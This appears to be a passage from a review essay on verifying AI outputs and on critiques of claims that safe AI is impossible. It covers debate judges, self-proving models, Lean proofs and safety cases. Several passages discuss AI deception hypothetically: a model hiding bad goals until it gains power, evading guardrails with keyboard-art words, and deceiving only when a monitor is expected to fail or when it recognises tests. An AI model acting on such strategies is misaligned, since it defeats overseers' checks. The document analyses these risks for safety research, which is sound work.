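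Debate helped the human judges, especially the less confident ones, but results for model judges were mixed. Without any added background beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40% after debate (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = 0.068). Only the rise is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and only narrowly. Even if debate had no effect, 40 comparisons would produce about two results below 0.05, so neither figure is strong evidence alone. But they give little support to the idea that a weak model can safely replace the human judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion.

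Human judges also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier who carries out every check exactly, and that earlier guarantees by the same researchers assumed independent rounds. In the network protocol, each round has a fresh coin toss, so 20 rounds reduce the risk of accepting a false answer to about one in a million. But a person with a misconception will bring it to every round, so repetition doesn't reduce the errors it causes.

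### Models that prove their own outputs

These problems disappear if the verifier is a short program proved to be sound. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to convince such a program. The verifier receives a question x and the model's answer y, asks the model some questions, and accepts or rejects. It is sound if, for every x, every wrong y and every possible model, it accepts with probability at most some small number s.

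A model is β-self-proving if the verifier accepts its output with probability at least β, averaged over the questions it is likely to get. This guarantee is an average because training can't ensure that the model succeeds on every question. The verifier is fixed, so its guarantee can hold for every question, and it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. If β is 96% and s is 1%, at least 95% of the model's answers are correct on average. An ordinary accuracy score could establish that too, but it wouldn't help a user decide whether to trust a particular answer.

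Amit and colleagues tested this with a small transformer that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 30 and 42 the answer is 6, and a proof can consist of the numbers 3 and −2, because

3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6.

Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide the left-hand side, which equals 6, so it can't be larger than 6. The verifier only has to confirm this sum and check that 6 divides both numbers. According to Paper Notes' summary of *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, the best version of the model proved 96% of its answers. The verifier may reject a correct answer, because the model can find the right divisor but fail to prove it.

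One way to train such a model is to reward it whenever the verifier accepts. This is much safer than rewarding it for satisfying a human evaluator because, apart from the small error s, a sound verifier makes no mistakes that the model could learn to exploit. Developers now widely use similar methods that base the reward on automatic checks.

Writing the verifier is difficult because it requires an exact definition of a correct answer. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier along with the model. This could extend the approach to tasks for which nobody can write a verifier, but a learned verifier doesn't come with a proof that it will reject every wrong answer from every model.

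### Machine-checked mathematics

Lean, the proof checker that Mason and Anand used, is already a general-purpose verifier of this kind for mathematics. A model may need hours to find a proof, but Lean's check does not depend on how the model found it.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems and that many, but not all, have Lean proofs. OpenAI says some of the results without Lean proofs could contain issues. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, and that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. Mathematicians will have to check the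 rest by reading them.

An earlier test shows why machine-checking matters. In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at the ten research problems of the First Proof challenge, without machine-checked proofs. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after expert feedback, at least five were probably correct, but that experts had found an error in a proof OpenAI had been confident in. In August, the company released ten results with complete Lean proofs. Quartz notes that the files didn't contain "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a step they haven't proved.

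A proof checker can confirm a proof without confirming that the formal statement means what people think it means. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that for every even number n from 4 upward, there are numbers p and q such that "p and q are prime and n = p + q". If somebody writes "if p and q are prime, then n = p + q" instead, the statement becomes easy to prove. Choosing 1 for both p and q makes the "if" condition false, because 1 isn't prime, so the statement holds automatically. Lean would accept this proof, even though it has no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture.

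The risk is greater when a model writes the formal statement as well as the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, a tool that translates a problem into Lean and then proves it, while a separate program checks every step. The checker can't detect a mistranslation, and training that rewards finished proofs could favour translations that are easy to prove. Someone has to read the formal statement, the definitions it uses and any extra axioms it assumes, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

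Even experts can introduce small differences in the translation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used Lean to check their 2023 theorem about debates with random judgements, but the Lean version uses a different source of randomness and different constants from the published protocol.

### Correct answers and honest models

A valid proof shows that an answer is correct, but it doesn't show that the model is honest. When Lean is the evaluator, an evaluation simulator tries to give answers that Lean will accept, and those are the correct ones. An honest model could submit the same proofs, so accepted proofs can't show how a model will answer when no checker is available. A model can also mislead people with a valid proof about a program, for example by not mentioning that the specification omits something important.

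Most questions people ask also have no formal statement, so there is no theorem to prove about whether a business plan will harm anyone or whether a diamond is still on its pedestal. Debate can handle informal questions, but the judge must eventually be able to check something. Irving and colleagues observe that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

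## Do these results show that safe or honest AI is impossible?

Several authors have used theorems like the ones above to argue that nobody can make advanced AI reliably safe. A theorem about every possible program can't establish this on its own. Each author adds a premise that connects the theorem to the systems people build or plan to build, and these premises deserve more scrutiny than the theorems.

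### Safety as certainty

Brcic and Yampolskiy want safety research to start from the hypothesised limits of AI and work inwards, instead of reacting to each new system. They conclude from the theorems of Gödel, Turing and others that no one can give a 100% guarantee of security.

Roman Yampolskiy has a broader thesis, which he calls unverifiability. According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), he introduced the term in 2017 for the impossibility of fully verifying proofs, software and intelligent agents. One reason is that somebody has to check the verifier, then whatever checked the verifier, and so on. Having the verifier check itself doesn't solve this, because Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system can't, in general, prove its own soundness.

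The argument that these results make safe AI impossible also assumes that safety requires certainty. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe safety as a search for worst-case guarantees against an ideal adversary, so anything less than certainty falls short by definition. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-billion risk would need a further argument to conclude that safe AI is impossible. Brcic and Yampolskiy also classify unverifiability as a result about formal mathematical models, not about systems that learn from data.

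Every check could itself be mistaken and need checking, but this is true of arithmetic too. Nobody can prove beyond all doubt that every check of a long multiplication was free of mistakes, but repeated checks can make the chance of an undetected error too small to matter. If three proof checkers each accept one faulty proof in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, all three will accept only one in a billion.

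### Two goals that fit the same evidence

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, published in Scientific American, that researchers trying to align AI with human values are attempting the impossible. In his example, a model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth only until it gains power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lie. Every observation before that date fits both possibilities. The date has passed, but the argument works equally well with a later one.

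This is a version of a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed about all reasoning from experience. Any set of observations fits infinitely many rules, including rules that change tomorrow. The mathematical version is the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that every learning method does equally well on average when all possible problems are weighted equally. For example, if we treat every possible sequence of truths and lies as equally likely, a model that has told the truth in 1,000 conversations still has a 50% chance of lying in the next one.

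Equal weighting makes the evidence worthless here. It would also make a bridge's safety record worthless, so it can't be the right way to treat evidence in general. Arvan does argue that AI deserves special suspicion, because a model with bad goals would do best to hide them until it had power. This is a good argument against relying on tests to expose such a model, but it doesn't show that such models are as likely as honest ones.

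Arvan thinks that studying a model's internals is no better, because researchers can study them in only a tiny fraction of possible situations. But a model that waits until it has power before lying must compute whether it has power yet, and an honest model doesn't need that computation to decide whether to lie. With the threshold systems, we can tell the systems in every pair apart by reading one weight, without any queries. Nobody can read a large language model that easily, so Arvan is right to doubt present methods. The obstacle is then the difficulty of understanding the network, and the existence of infinitely many rival goals doesn't prove that we can never overcome it.

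He proposes using police, military and social practices to deter AI systems from misbehaving, as we do with people. But evidence that this works would also come from a limited number of situations, so his argument, if sound, would count against his proposal.

### An unprovable fact about a forbidden prompt

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, uses Gödel's theorem to argue that no set of guardrails can enforce a policy about which prompts an AI system will accept. He uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of the theorem, which concerns the length of computer programs.

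A very short program can print the letter "a" a million times. Most strings of that length have no such pattern, and the shortest program that prints one is about as long as the string. Chaitin showed that a proof system has a limit beyond which it can't prove that a particular string needs a program that long. Suppose it could prove, for some string, that every program that prints it is longer than a million bits. A short program could then search through all proofs until it found one like this, and print the string that the proof is about. That program would need only the rules for checking proofs and the number one million, so it could be far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the proof.

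Vassilev applies this to the prompts a policy forbids. There are infinitely many of these, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words. So some forbidden prompts can't be printed by any short program, and a guardrail can't prove this about them. He concludes that, whatever the policy, some prompts will evade it and make the system give out harmful information.

The missing premise is that a guardrail must prove that no short program can print a prompt before it can block that prompt. Vassilev doesn't argue for this, and it is false. For example, a filter can perfectly enforce a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb" by looking for the word. It blocks all of the infinitely many forbidden prompts, even though it can't prove how long a program would have to be to print some of them.

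The version for prompts of limited length has another flaw. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement that the guardrail fails to prove is false, so a reliable guardrail should not prove it.

Vassilev may nevertheless be right that no filter will catch every harmful request. A policy against helping people make bombs concerns the meaning of text, and he cites attackers who got past such guardrails by drawing words with keyboard characters. Ball and colleagues' cryptographic result about filters gives his claim better theoretical support. Vassilev's practical advice, to keep searching for new attacks and updating the policy, is sensible and doesn't depend on Gödel.

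### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) begins with an argument called the Enumeration Paradox. We use machine learning because we can't write down all the rules for complex behaviour. To make a model safe, we would have to give it examples covering those rules in every context, which we could produce only if we had already written the rules down. Yao concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible, and offers five mathematical "pillars" as confirmation.

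The paradox depends on the premise that a model must see examples from every context. But people use machine learning because models generalise. For example, an image classifier can recognise cats that weren't in its training data. Generalisation might not reach far enough to make a powerful system safe, but this is an unproven assumption in the paradox.

In the most dramatic part of the argument, Yao treats every setting of a network's weights as a point in space and claims that the robustly safe networks have zero volume, so training would almost certainly never reach one. Yao assumes that a safe network has some margin of safety and argues that a tiny change to the weights can always remove it. This doesn't follow, because if the margin is well above the requirement and changes smoothly with the weights, a small enough change leaves it above the requirement.

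The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1, is a counterexample to the claim that acceptable networks form a set with zero volume. Its output is required to stay below 1.5 and never exceeds 1. If we change each of its four weights by up to 10%, the largest possible output is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, so all of these nearby networks are acceptable too, and together they have nonzero volume. Yao's own experiment also fits the claim badly, because 186 of its 50,000 randomly chosen policies (0.372%) had a hazard rate below 1%. Random sampling would almost surely find none in a set with zero volume.

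Safe networks could still be rare, and Yao calculates that perfectly safe functions are a minute fraction of all possible functions. This rarity would prevent developers from building a safe network only if they searched at random. Engineers can build calculators, for example, even though almost no functions add numbers correctly by the same count.

The computational pillar has a much better proof. Yao turns a logical formula into a policy that acts unsafely whenever the formula is false, so checking that the policy is always safe means checking that the formula is always true. This problem is coNP-complete, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in NP. Yao adds that the result holds even if we tolerate errors on some fraction of inputs, but that fraction must be smaller than one input's share of the total. With ten on-off variables there are 1,024 possible inputs,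 so the tolerance must be below 1 in 1,024, and a single unsafe input exceeds it. If we could tolerate errors on 1% of inputs, about 300 random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the policy is within that limit.

Yao anticipates the objection that worst cases may be rare, and replies that a capable system with bad goals will look for them. This is a good reason to want a system that is safe on every input. But the theorem is about a verifier that can judge every policy, including those built from hard logical formulas. Developers don't need such a verifier if they can prove that one carefully chosen policy is safe on every input.

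### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita adds that an AI might change its own code after a verifier has approved it. He represents self-modification as a rule that takes the code of one version and returns the code of the next. He proves that, for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the change preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which applies because preserving this status is a property of the program's behaviour.

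He concludes from this that a system can have a lasting certificate of safety only if it has stopped changing what it does, and that such a system is no longer generally intelligent. The second claim depends on his definition of general intelligence, which includes open-ended self-modification.

The first half doesn't follow from the theorem, as his own example shows. In that example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the rule produces a new version that answers at most one input, the number 0. So if we know that the current version is safe, we also know that the next one won't be. The undecidable question is whether an arbitrary program was safe to begin with.

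Other rules make the safety of future versions undecidable. Suppose the new version gives the same answers as the old one until it reaches an input on which the old one would have answered 1, and from then on never answers. To predict whether the new version is safe, a verifier has to determine whether the old one ever answers 1, and no algorithm can decide this for every program, even among those that always answer. But some systems can change forever without this problem. For example, if version k answers every input with the number k, each version behaves differently from the last, but all of them answer every input.

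Developers can also restrict the changes a system makes to itself. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may no longer apply if the system can choose only from a small, fixed set of modifications, though he thinks it would lose some of its capacity to improve itself. Developers could instead stop the system after every change and verify it again before it resumes, which takes time.

He then considers having one AI supervise another. A supervisor weaker than the system it checks would see only part of that system's behaviour and could miss a violation. He argues that a supervisor strong enough to see all of it would itself be a general AI and would need its own supervisor. He concludes that adding more supervisors never ends this regress.

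The theorem about supervisors applies only if each one is Turing-complete and modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita argues for the first condition but only assumes the second. A supervisor could run fixed code, and it doesn't have to be as intelligent as the system it supervises if that system must supply a proof. A proof checker such as Lean can check proofs from a more capable prover without rewriting itself.

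In his last theorem, he proves that a verifier using any fixed schedule of finitely many checks at each stage can approve a system that is unsafe at every stage, unless the verifier rejects systems that pass all its checks. The system he constructs behaves properly on the scheduled inputs and badly on all the others. Its designer has to know the schedule in advance, and one unscheduled test would reveal its bad behavior.

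### Well-behaved parts and harmful wholes

Großmann's position is more moderate than his title, *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He argues against the idea that anyone could solve alignment once and for all, but he says that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and that alignment research remains useful for reducing risk.

He uses the worst-case theorems about verification and adds the premise that an adequate guarantee must cover open-ended use. Unlike several of the other authors, he argues for his premise. A rare failure will happen often in a system that people use millions of times, an AI that copies itself could multiply one failure, and competition may favour systems that perform well at the expense of safety. These are good reasons to want very low failure rates, but they don't show that low enough rates are impossible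 for every system worth using.

Großmann's claim that alignment would not be sufficient doesn't depend on an impossibility theorem. His example is predictive policing, where a system sends police to places with a lot of recorded crime. The police then record more crime there, so the system sends more police. A 2018 study by Danielle Ensign and colleagues found that this loop can run out of control even if the police accurately record the crime rate wherever they go. The system follows its data correctly but causes harm by affecting which data is collected.

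Großmann also cites experiments in which groups of AI agents behaved worse than individual agents. In one, multi-agent organisations achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He concedes that none of these studies established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The studies support a practical warning that a certificate for one model doesn't automatically extend to a thousand copies working together.

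### The price of agreement

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) quantifies the communication people and AI systems need in order to agree. It does not determine whether alignment is possible.

In Nayebi's framework, N participants have M tasks. Each task has up to D possible states, and a function scores each state from 0 to 1, for example by how well someone has cleaned a kitchen. The participants start with different beliefs about the actual state, so they expect different scores. They exchange messages and update their beliefs until, for every task, their expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ.

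Nayebi proves that fully rational participants with unlimited computing power can always reach agreement. To bring the overall probability of failure down to δ, they need at most on the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. D can be enormous, because it doubles with every yes-or-no fact needed to describe a state. But this formula says how many messages are enough, not how many are necessary.

For the necessary amount, Nayebi gives a lower bound on the order of

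MN² log(1/ε)

bits for some tasks, whatever method the participants use. In the proof, each participant holds a private number, and the score depends on the sum. For two participants to agree within ε with probability 1 − δ, one must send the other at least log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 5.6 bits. Nayebi then multiplies by the number of pairs and the number of tasks. For 100 participants and 1,000 tasks the total is about 28 million bits, or the size of one phone photograph. The cost becomes prohibitive only if the number of distinct tasks or participants is astronomically large.

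Multiplying by the number of pairs is also a mistake, because one message can help many pairs at once. One of the 100 participants could collect the others' numbers, add them to its own and send back the total. This takes 198 messages for 4,950 pairs, though each message is a few bits longer than before because the rounding errors add up. The proof therefore doesn't support the N² in the lower bound, but the amount of communication should still grow in proportion to the number of separate tasks.

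This lower bound doesn't contain D either, so it doesn't show that agreement takes a lot of communication when the number of states is large. Later versions of the work add lower bounds that do grow with D, under further assumptions about how the participants communicate. The amount of communication needed also depends heavily on the participants' starting beliefs. Scott Aaronson had already shown that two participants who begin with the same beliefs can agree using a number of messages that doesn't depend on D.

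Nayebi also assumes that the participants cooperate and report their expectations sincerely. Agreement is a useful goal, but it isn't the same as honesty or truth, since two participants can agree on a false answer. If one of them wants to deceive the other, the resources needed to reach agreement are no longer the main problem.

### Proofs about a model of the world

Engineers rarely prove that a machine can never cause harm. Yao puts the reliability of commercial aviation at about 99.9999% (six nines) after a century of learning from crashes, and takes this as evidence that AI will never reach the 99.9999999% (nine nines) that society will demand. Aviation also shows that people will use a dangerous technology without a proof of perfect safety if the risk is low enough.

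How low the failure rate must be depends on how often the system acts and how bad a failure would be. Yao calculates that an AI making 1,000 decisions a second, with one failure in every billion, would fail about once every 11.6 days. That might be fine if a failure meant a misspelt word and intolerable if it meant the release of a pathogen, but no theorem about computation can determine which risks are acceptable.

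In 2024, David Dalrymple and co-authors proposed a more ambitious approach called guaranteed safe AI. As Großmann describes it, the approach combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to produce quantitative guarantees. The world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, the specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right. The worst-case theorems don't rule out such proofs, because developers can choose an AI and a world model that make a proof feasible.

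Großmann's main objection is that the guarantee depends on an accurate world model, which is a lot to assume in an open and changing environment. In one of his examples, an AI helps a drug company improve the way a protein binds to its target, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related kind of binding, and the same work becomes dangerous. A proof based on the earlier model would have been valid, but that model didn't include the new pathogen.

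Suppose a proof limits the probability of a disaster to one in a million if the world model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some important way. If we know nothing about what happens when the model is wrong, we can guarantee only that the overall probability of a disaster is at most about 1%. Nearly all of that 1% comes from the chance that the model is wrong, so better evidence for the model could reduce it far more than a better proof could.

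A mathematical proof can't show that a world model is accurate, because that has to be checked against the world. An inexact model can be good enough if it is deliberately pessimistic or allows for a range of possibilities, and operators can stop the system when observations fall outside that range. This works best where people understand the surroundings well and can limit what the AI does, and less well for an assistant that talks to millions of people about any topic. For the SmartVault, a world model that leaves out camera tampering might support a flawless proof that the screen will keep showing a diamond.

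### What a safety case can claim

Developers who can't prove that a system is safe can still make a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long made such cases. An impossibility theorem could contradict a safety case for AI if the developers claimed too much, for example that their method would correctly judge any program, or that good behaviour in tests proved good behaviour in use even for a model that can recognise a test.

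These theorems do not rule out more modest claims. Suppose a developer argues that a model tries to deceive a user in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations, and that a monitor misses at most 1 in 100 attempts. If the two rates are independent, at most 1 in 100,000 conversations contains an attempt that the monitor misses. No theorem contradicts that figure, but the evidence for it may be poor.

The monitor's rate, for instance, probably comes from attempts that researchers staged. A model that tried to deceive users only when it expected the monitor to fail could succeed nearly every time, which would raise the limit to 1 in 1,000. The first rate is also doubtful if it comes from tests that the model could recognise. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported awareness of being tested, so a developer making this argument about that model would also need evidence from real conversations.
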